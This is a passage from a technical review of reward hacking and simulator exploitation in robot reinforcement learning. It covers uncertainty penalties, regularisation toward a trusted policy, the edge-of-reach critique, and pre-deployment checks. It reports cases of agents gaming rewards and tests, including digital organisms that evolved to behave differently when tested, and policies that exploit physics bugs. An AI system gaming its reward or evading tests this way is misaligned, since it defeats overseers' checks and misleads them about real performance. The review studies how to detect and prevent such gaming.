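| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Variance of the ensemble | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
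| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| One network against the rest | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the networks' disagreement with the noise they predict, did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, though, all the useful penalties became less accurate on the exploiting policies, which they are meant to detect.

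Lu and colleagues also found that errors came in spikes during a rollout rather than simply accumulating, and that the simulator often returned to valid states after a spike. The better penalties detected the spikes well but were less good at detecting states far from the recordings, partly because a simulator can be accurate in unfamiliar states.

A penalty that detects the spikes makes longer rollouts usable. A single configuration for all the D4RL tasks, with 20-step rollouts, the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty and an automatically adjusted λ, scored an average of 49.0. That was 43% better than MOPO, which used rollouts of at most 5 steps and was tuned separately for each task. Several things changed at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the better penalty alone. Tuning the new version separately for each task raised the average to 65.2, with rollouts of up to 47 steps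 and λ values up to 39.

### A hallucination score for imagined video

For policies trained on imagined video, an ensemble would require running several very large video models. *HaWMPO* instead uses one video model and trains a separate network to score its clips for hallucination. The video model receives five frames and eight robot actions and generates the next eight frames.

To make training examples for the scoring network, the researchers fed recorded actions to the video model. They compared the generated frames with the real ones for depth, movement and visual features, and also rated the image quality. The four results together gave a score H between 0 and 1, where higher means worse. After training, the network can estimate H without any real frames. The policy's reward R for each clip then becomes

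(1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3, a clip with H = 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward.

People labelled 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated. In pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful clip, the network scored the hallucinated one as worse 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by image quality alone identified it only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a clip's sharpness is not evidence that it is accurate.

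The researchers then trained a robot policy in the video model with and without the score, and tested it on three groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark:

| Tasks | Before training | Trained without the score | Trained with the score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

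Training in the video model produced most of the improvement, even without the score. Adding the score raised the average result by 2.8 points but lowered the result on the Goal tasks. A stronger penalty, α = 1, raised the Goal result to 66.2%. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts before training, 29 after training with WoVR (the earlier method this one builds on), and 32 after training with the score, though the three extra successes over WoVR could easily be luck.

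Discounting the reward by multiplication only weakly deters the policy from exploiting hallucinated successes. With α = 0.3, even the worst hallucinated success gets 70% of its original reward, while an accurately simulated failure gets zero. The training algorithm also subtracts the average reward of a group of rollouts and divides by their spread. If one rollout is a hallucinated success and the others all fail, cutting its reward from 1 to 0.7 shrinks the average and the spread in proportion, so the policy update stays the same. The discount matters only when another rollout in the group also has a nonzero reward. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, could give a hallucinated success a lower reward than an accurately simulated failure.

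### Staying close to a trusted policy

None of these penalties would stop the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because a simulator can predict the circling accurately. Keeping the policy close to a trusted one can guard against flaws in both the simulator and the reward. Designers usually write a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, and recordings mostly contain ordinary behaviour, so the reward and the simulator both tend to be most accurate for that behaviour.

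*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises the reward half of this argument with a definition and a theorem. It starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of how people normally drive. A proxy reward is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

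This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. The narrower definition excludes proxies that were never sensible and doesn't count a policy as hacking merely because it is mediocre.

The theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. Write F for the new policy's share of visits and F₀ for the base policy's. Their χ² ("chi-squared") divergence is

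χ² = Σ F²/F₀ − 1

The new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

(gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Take r = 0.8. If the proxy reward rises by 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. Training therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ².

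Suppose a new policy spends half its time in a state where the base policy spends 1%. The χ² divergence is then about 24. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, χ² rises to about 2,500. The KL divergence, which developers commonly use to keep a chatbot close to its earlier version, rises only from 1.6 to 3.9. A χ² penalty is therefore much larger than a KL penalty for states that the base policy almost never visits.

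Comparing states matters because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost all penalties based only on actions fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

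They tested the method in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used for reward hacking, or versions of them, and in a small game. In the insulin task they made health the true reward and cost the faulty proxy, the reverse of the original arrangement. In the game, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

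| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy, while those trained with the χ² penalty did better than the base policy in all four tasks. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. For a chatbot, where penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward,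 which a designer with only the proxy reward couldn't identify.

The same penalty can help against simulator errors as well as reward errors if the base policy made the recordings. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for fitted simulators weakens as the largest ratio of a policy's visits to the recorded visits grows. The χ² divergence averages that kind of ratio, so penalizing it keeps the new policy's visits similar to those in the recordings.

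Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this, and they say their work resembles offline reinforcement learning only superficially. Their theorem also assumes that both policies run in the same world. If a contact error adds 5% to the speed of every simulated gait, including the base policy's, the states it produces resemble those the base policy already visits, so the penalty can't detect the error.

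The penalty also requires a trusted policy, and it excludes good strange behaviour along with bad. It would probably have prevented the six-legged robot from learning to walk on its elbows.

### Stopping early

Training usually moves a policy away from its starting point in small steps, so engineers can also keep it close by stopping training sooner. They periodically test saved versions on the real robot and keep the last one that improved. Yin and colleagues recommended such tests for PlayWorld.

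*HaWMPO* reports that without the hallucination score, success on the Object tasks was 50.4% after 80 training steps, 54.2% after 120 and 49.6% after 200. With the score as a penalty, success stayed between 52.2% and 52.8%, so it depended less on when training stopped.

A drop of this size would be hard to detect on a real robot. Engineers would need nearly 1,000 attempts with each version to distinguish 54.2% from 49.6% with reasonable confidence. With a few dozen attempts, they could detect a collapse in performance but not a slow decline.

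### The edge-of-reach objection

The D4RL results suggest that uncertainty penalties work because they stop policies from exploiting the simulator. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that on this benchmark they mostly fix something else. (The lead author is Anya Sims, not the Karl Sims who bred virtual creatures. Cong Lu also led the comparison of penalties.)

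Their experiment replaces the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaves everything else unchanged. A perfect simulator has no errors to exploit, so the uncertainty penalty becomes zero and results should improve. The table averages three sets of recordings for each robot. MOBILE was the leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the paper's own:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true dynamics |
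|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The cause lies in how these algorithms handle short rollouts. They train a network Q to estimate the return that will follow each action, and update it with

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next.

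Suppose the recordings cover the first 10 metres of a corridor, the robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts last 5 steps. The robot can get past 14 metres only on its last step. The rollout then ends, so the algorithm never simulates an action from there and never updates Q for those positions. If Q starts out far too high there, nothing corrects it. The error spreads back to earlier states through the updates, and the policy learns to head for the far end of the corridor. Sims and colleagues call such positions *edge-of-reach* states.

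"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" reproduces the failure in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to head for unfamiliar states, and collapsed after about 160 rounds. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states that came up in training, solved the problem. On the D4RL benchmark, the Q-values grew so large that the simulator would have had to give rewards of around 100 million to justify them. Its rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

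RAVL trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates tend to diverge for edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest makes overestimation there less likely. Uncertainty penalties have a similar effect by accident, because edge-of-reach states usually lie far from the recordings, where u is high.

This weakens the benchmark evidence for MOPO and its successors, because a higher D4RL score with the penalty no longer shows that the policy was exploiting the simulator without it. The objection may also apply to Lu and colleagues' finding that longer rollouts help, since longer rollouts let the agent act in more states.

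The objection doesn't show that simulator exploitation is rare. Sims and colleagues call errors in the dynamics a separate problem, note that simulators for D4RL are unusually accurate, and suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty for less accurate simulators. Lu and colleagues found policies on the same benchmark whose returns the simulator overestimated. Some of the clearest cases of exploitation also can't be edge-of-reach failures. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to make fireballs vanish, and the evolutionary algorithm that trained it scored whole rollouts and used no Q network.

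## Testing for exploitation before deployment

Before deploying a trained policy, engineers can check it for exploitation by running it in a second simulator, comparing a few real trials with the simulator's predictions, looking for violations of physical laws, or watching the simulated robot. Each check misses some kinds of error, and few studies have measured how well passing these checks predicts success on a real robot.

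### A second simulator

A policy that relies on a bug in one physics engine should do badly in an engine without that bug. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained simulated Unitree G1 humanoids to imitate 14 recorded movements, then ran the policies in four simulators. A run failed if the robot's body parts were ever more than 0.5 m from their targets on average. The table gives the share of successful runs:

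| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, so two simulators can give very different results even when they share an engine. Training in the first three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56%. Randomising the parameters of a single simulator may not produce the same gain. On one movement, policies trained this way in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, while the policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in every run.

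A policy may score lower in a second simulator just because the two simulators have different settings, so a drop doesn't prove that it was exploiting the first. In *∇Mimic* (2026), humanoid policies moved between two engines with no measurable loss once both used the same robot model and solver settings. Switching on collisions between the robot's own body parts made a much bigger difference, lowering another method's score from 0.87 to 0.75. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on legged robots, traces a failure in MuJoCo to setting the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero, which is the default in Isaac Gym. With a small positive value, the policy passed every reported test.

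The second simulator has its own errors. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports a policy that swayed from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet drifted across the floor in MuJoCo. Adjusting MuJoCo's friction then gave a tracking error that the paper describes as artificially low.

Passing the test is also weak evidence, because two engines can share an error and the test may be too easy. *GBC* (2025) nevertheless treats a successful run in MuJoCo as a sign of "strong potential for sim-to-real deployment". In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), every policy completed all 1,024 test movements in MuJoCo without falling, so the researchers had to compare tracking errors instead. *PHUMA* (2025) shows that the usual 0.5 m limit, which Lei and colleagues also used, hides differences that a 0.15 m limit reveals.

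Lei and colleagues ran policies trained in several simulators on a real G1, and all of them worked. They report no hardware runs for policies trained in only one simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether failing in MuJoCo predicts failing on the robot.

A check also becomes less informative once its results influence training. *Booster Lab* (2026) tests each humanoid policy in MuJoCo, then in a third simulator, Webots, and then on the robot. Developers can use failures at any stage to change the training and start again. This is sensible, but after enough rounds it selects policies that pass in MuJoCo and Webots, whether or not they work in reality. Lehman and colleagues recount an extreme case. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The test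 always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test and replicated faster outside it.

### Comparing predictions with real trials

An exploit improves simulated results without improving real ones, so engineers can test an early and a late version of a policy on the robot and compare the gains. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) did this for policies that an AI agent had optimised. Their success rate rose from 0.53 to 0.64 in simulation and from 0.51 to 0.68 on real robots. The paper presents this as evidence that the policies were not merely exploiting the simulator. But the policies were also fine-tuned on real data, which could have raised the real success rate even if some of the simulated gain came from exploits.

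A gap between simulated and real results can have many causes besides exploitation. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one controller completed its tasks on seven kinds of humanoid, but all seven followed speed commands less accurately than in simulation. The gap varied widely between robots, which the researchers attribute to differences in gears, joints and motors. In *Switch-JustDance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had humanoids play a dance game with the game's motion controller fixed to one hand, and found that simulation tended to overestimate the robustness of three published humanoid controllers. The game costs far less than a motion-capture system, but its score is another proxy, since a player can score well without moving the legs.

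A few paired trials can correct a simulator's prediction. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers repeat 20 of those trials on the real robot, which succeeds in 13, while the simulated robot succeeded in 18. The simulated success rate was 25 percentage points too high in these trials, so the corrected estimate is 65%. *Physical AI* reports that this kind of correction reduces the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%, so most of them are still necessary.

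Engineers often only need to know which policy is best. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared nine navigation policies in a simulated scan of their lab and on a real wheeled robot. Some policies had learned to slide along simulated walls after hitting them, which took them through places a real robot could not enter. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. On a score that also counts route length, the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. After the team adjusted a few simulator settings, the correlation rose to 0.844 and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5. They chose the settings using the same nine policies, so these figures probably overstate how well the adjusted simulator would rank new ones.

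Some recent simulators rank policies much better. *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator, gave eight robot policies scores that correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, although it mostly underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 points.

Other results are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real runs. The average rank correlations between simulated and real performance were 0.400, 0.575 and 0.700 for the three simulators. With only five policies, a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time in a single comparison.

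Many of these policies learned mainly from real demonstrations, so they had little chance to learn a simulator's errors. A simulator that ranks them well may still misrank policies trained inside it, as happened with the agents that slid along walls. *A Practical Recipe* partly supports this concern. A little fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations raised the best simulator's average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the simulator became worse at showing which scene changes would hurt the policies. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

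### Physical laws and video

Some checks need neither a robot nor a second simulator. On fixed ground, a robot's energy can rise during a time step of length h by no more than the work its motors do:

E_new − E_old ≤ h × Σ torque × joint speed

The sum runs over the joints, and E has to include energy stored in springs and compressed contacts. A program can log both sides and flag any step where the left side is clearly larger. Sims's twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots would fail this test. The can that flew out of the basket in RoboTwin would also fail, because its kinetic energy grew about 12,000-fold in a single step, while gravity could have changed its speed by only 0.04 m/s. SimuGuard's exact replay can then help find the cause.

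An energy check would probably miss the box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game if it treated the force that moves each agent as a motor. A momentum check would detect it, because the agent and box speed up together without any external force. Neither check would detect a simulated motor that is too strong, since a stronger motor doesn't violate any law of physics.

Engineers can also compare results with a known limit. A result that beats the limit shows that something is wrong, even if nobody knows the cause. For example, the agents that slid along walls sometimes took routes shorter than the shortest route a robot could take, which Kadian and colleagues call "better than optimal".

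Watching the policy act catches many faults that don't show up in its scores. Krcah, for example, saw that his record jumpers were falling on their heads. Watching can also show that similar scores have different causes. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy moved a bowl and a spoon with a success rate of 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, but its behavior differed between the two. The real robot picked up the spoon smoothly on the first try.

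Reviewing video can miss exploits, because a simulated motion can look reasonable and still be impossible for the real robot. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a system for training humanoids, lists inaccurately simulated motors and contacts among the main problems, along with policies whose movements were too aggressive for real motors to follow.

### The Robotic World Model audit

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) tested which checks predict whether a learned simulator will produce a working policy. It examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Policies train in it for 100 simulated steps at a time, or two seconds.

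Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, mostly on a 2017 laptop. The model's developers had released one trained copy of the network and 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, trained 101 simulators and tested policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model, which stood in for the real robot. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model. The experiments covered only one trotting gait on flat ground, and the results may not carry over to hardware or other robots.

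The first question was how to train the simulator. The Robotic World Model learns from its own rollouts of eight steps, so it has to cope with its own mistakes. The usual alternative predicts every step from the true previous state. The table compares the two on recordings held back from training:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with the usual training, divided by error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

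Simulators trained on rollouts were slightly less accurate one step ahead than those trained on single steps, but much more accurate over long horizons. At 368 steps, they were more accurate on all ten recorded episodes. This may be because rollout training keeps small errors from growing. In a further test, a small error in the predicted state grew about 3.4-fold over two seconds in simulators trained one step ahead, but shrank by more than half in those trained on eight-step rollouts. The developers' released model doesn't fit this explanation, because its predictions were good even though small errors grew in it.

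The released model also estimates its own uncertainty from the disagreement between five predictions. At 100 steps, this disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. To be calibrated, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100 steps. A larger weight on an uncertainty penalty can compensate for a constant factor, but here no single weight would be right for the whole rollout.

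### Recordings without a fall

Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators. Their predicted returns were 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model, so anyone choosing by predicted return would have picked one of them. The simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes, but in MuJoCo the same policies fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy from the released model fell in 10%.

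The 10,000 recorded time steps contain no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Training then took the policies into states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as the states the developers' policy visits. The simulators kept predicting that the robot would stay up, and the policies kept earning reward.

The missing falls are probably not the whole explanation. In a test, the released model predicted none of eight real falls, yet policies trained in it could walk, though unreliably. Singh also trained new simulators on 6 million steps from MuJoCo, including runs by policies that often fell. One of these predicted motion better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' policy in it, the imagined robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released model. Policies trained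 in a version that had received less training learned to end the imagined episode at once, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in how the new simulators were trained.

### Better predictions, worse policies

In the last experiment, Singh made 18 copies of the released model, each fine-tuned slightly on MuJoCo data, and trained two or three policies in each. All 18 copies predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them failed, meaning that most of the policies trained in each scored below 0.15 for walking. Standing still scores 0.07, and the developers' policy scores 0.94. Singh had introduced the walking score because an earlier measure ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine even though their policies only stood still.

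At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to stop the model from producing walking policies. The three simulators with the lowest one-step error all failed. Singh measured these errors on recordings of good walking, which provide little information about the states a half-trained policy reaches.

Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a much better check than measuring prediction error. Two measurements from these runs, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the network's predictions disagreed, each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the walking scores. The correlation for prediction error eight steps ahead was about −0.4. This was a secondary test, and the experiment did not settle its main questions statistically.

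All 19 simulators in the comparison were the released model or copies of it, so the check may only measure how much a copy differed from the original. The check also requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have. A good policy mostly visits states that occur in good walking, so the check could easily miss an error that rewards some other movement.

Singh also tested a physical-consistency check, which measures whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. Across 97 simulators, the size of the mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the error at 100 steps. The correlation fell to 0.83 when the commands came from a policy instead of a recording. A score based on such mismatches did no better than chance at detecting individual bad steps. Forcing the angles to match the speeds more than doubled the error at 368 steps.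 A consistent prediction can still be wrong, as when a simulated robot stays upright although a real one would have fallen.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Developers can also use an optimiser to find flaws before others do. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, did this at the games company Electronic Arts with a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally spend hours looking for tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper. The researchers instead trained an agent to score against it. They limited how often the agent could act and smoothed its stick movements, so that a human player could copy what it found.

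Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same flaws. In 20 separate runs, it settled on one kind of shot 9 times and another 11 times. Developers would have had to fix these before the agent was likely to find anything else. The new method, RAID, changes the reward instead:

1. Train an agent until it stops improving.
2. Record the type and average position of its shots over 100 goals.
3. Give the next agent no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position.
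4. Repeat with a new agent.

A search of ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer, and a separate search of 30 rounds took 48 hours. In the longer search, 19 of the 30 agents scored in at least 10% of their attempts. The researchers showed the results of their first search to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected and their program did not record at first.

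RAID can't distinguish exploits from good play, so a person has to review each strategy it finds. It also can't confirm that an exploit has been fixed, because two searches of the same game found somewhat different strategies, and an exploit missing from a new search may still work. To check a fix, testers have to try the exploit again themselves.

To search for flaws in a physics engine, developers could reward an agent for the energy its body gains beyond the work done by its motors. A high score would point to an error, so nobody would have to judge whether the behaviour was intended. However, this search would miss any flaw that conserves energy.

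Developers can measure how many bugs a search misses by planting known ones, much as Roth and colleagues planted answers for coding agents. The number of bugs found doesn't show this on its own. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), a system built on language models detected 82% of the bugs planted in its test tasks, more than human testers did. The humans had only five attempts and concentrated on finishing the tasks, so the comparison favours the system. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) also counts real bugs that agents find but nobody planted. A separate language model checks each report against the game's source code and the list of planted bugs, which the playing agent can't see.
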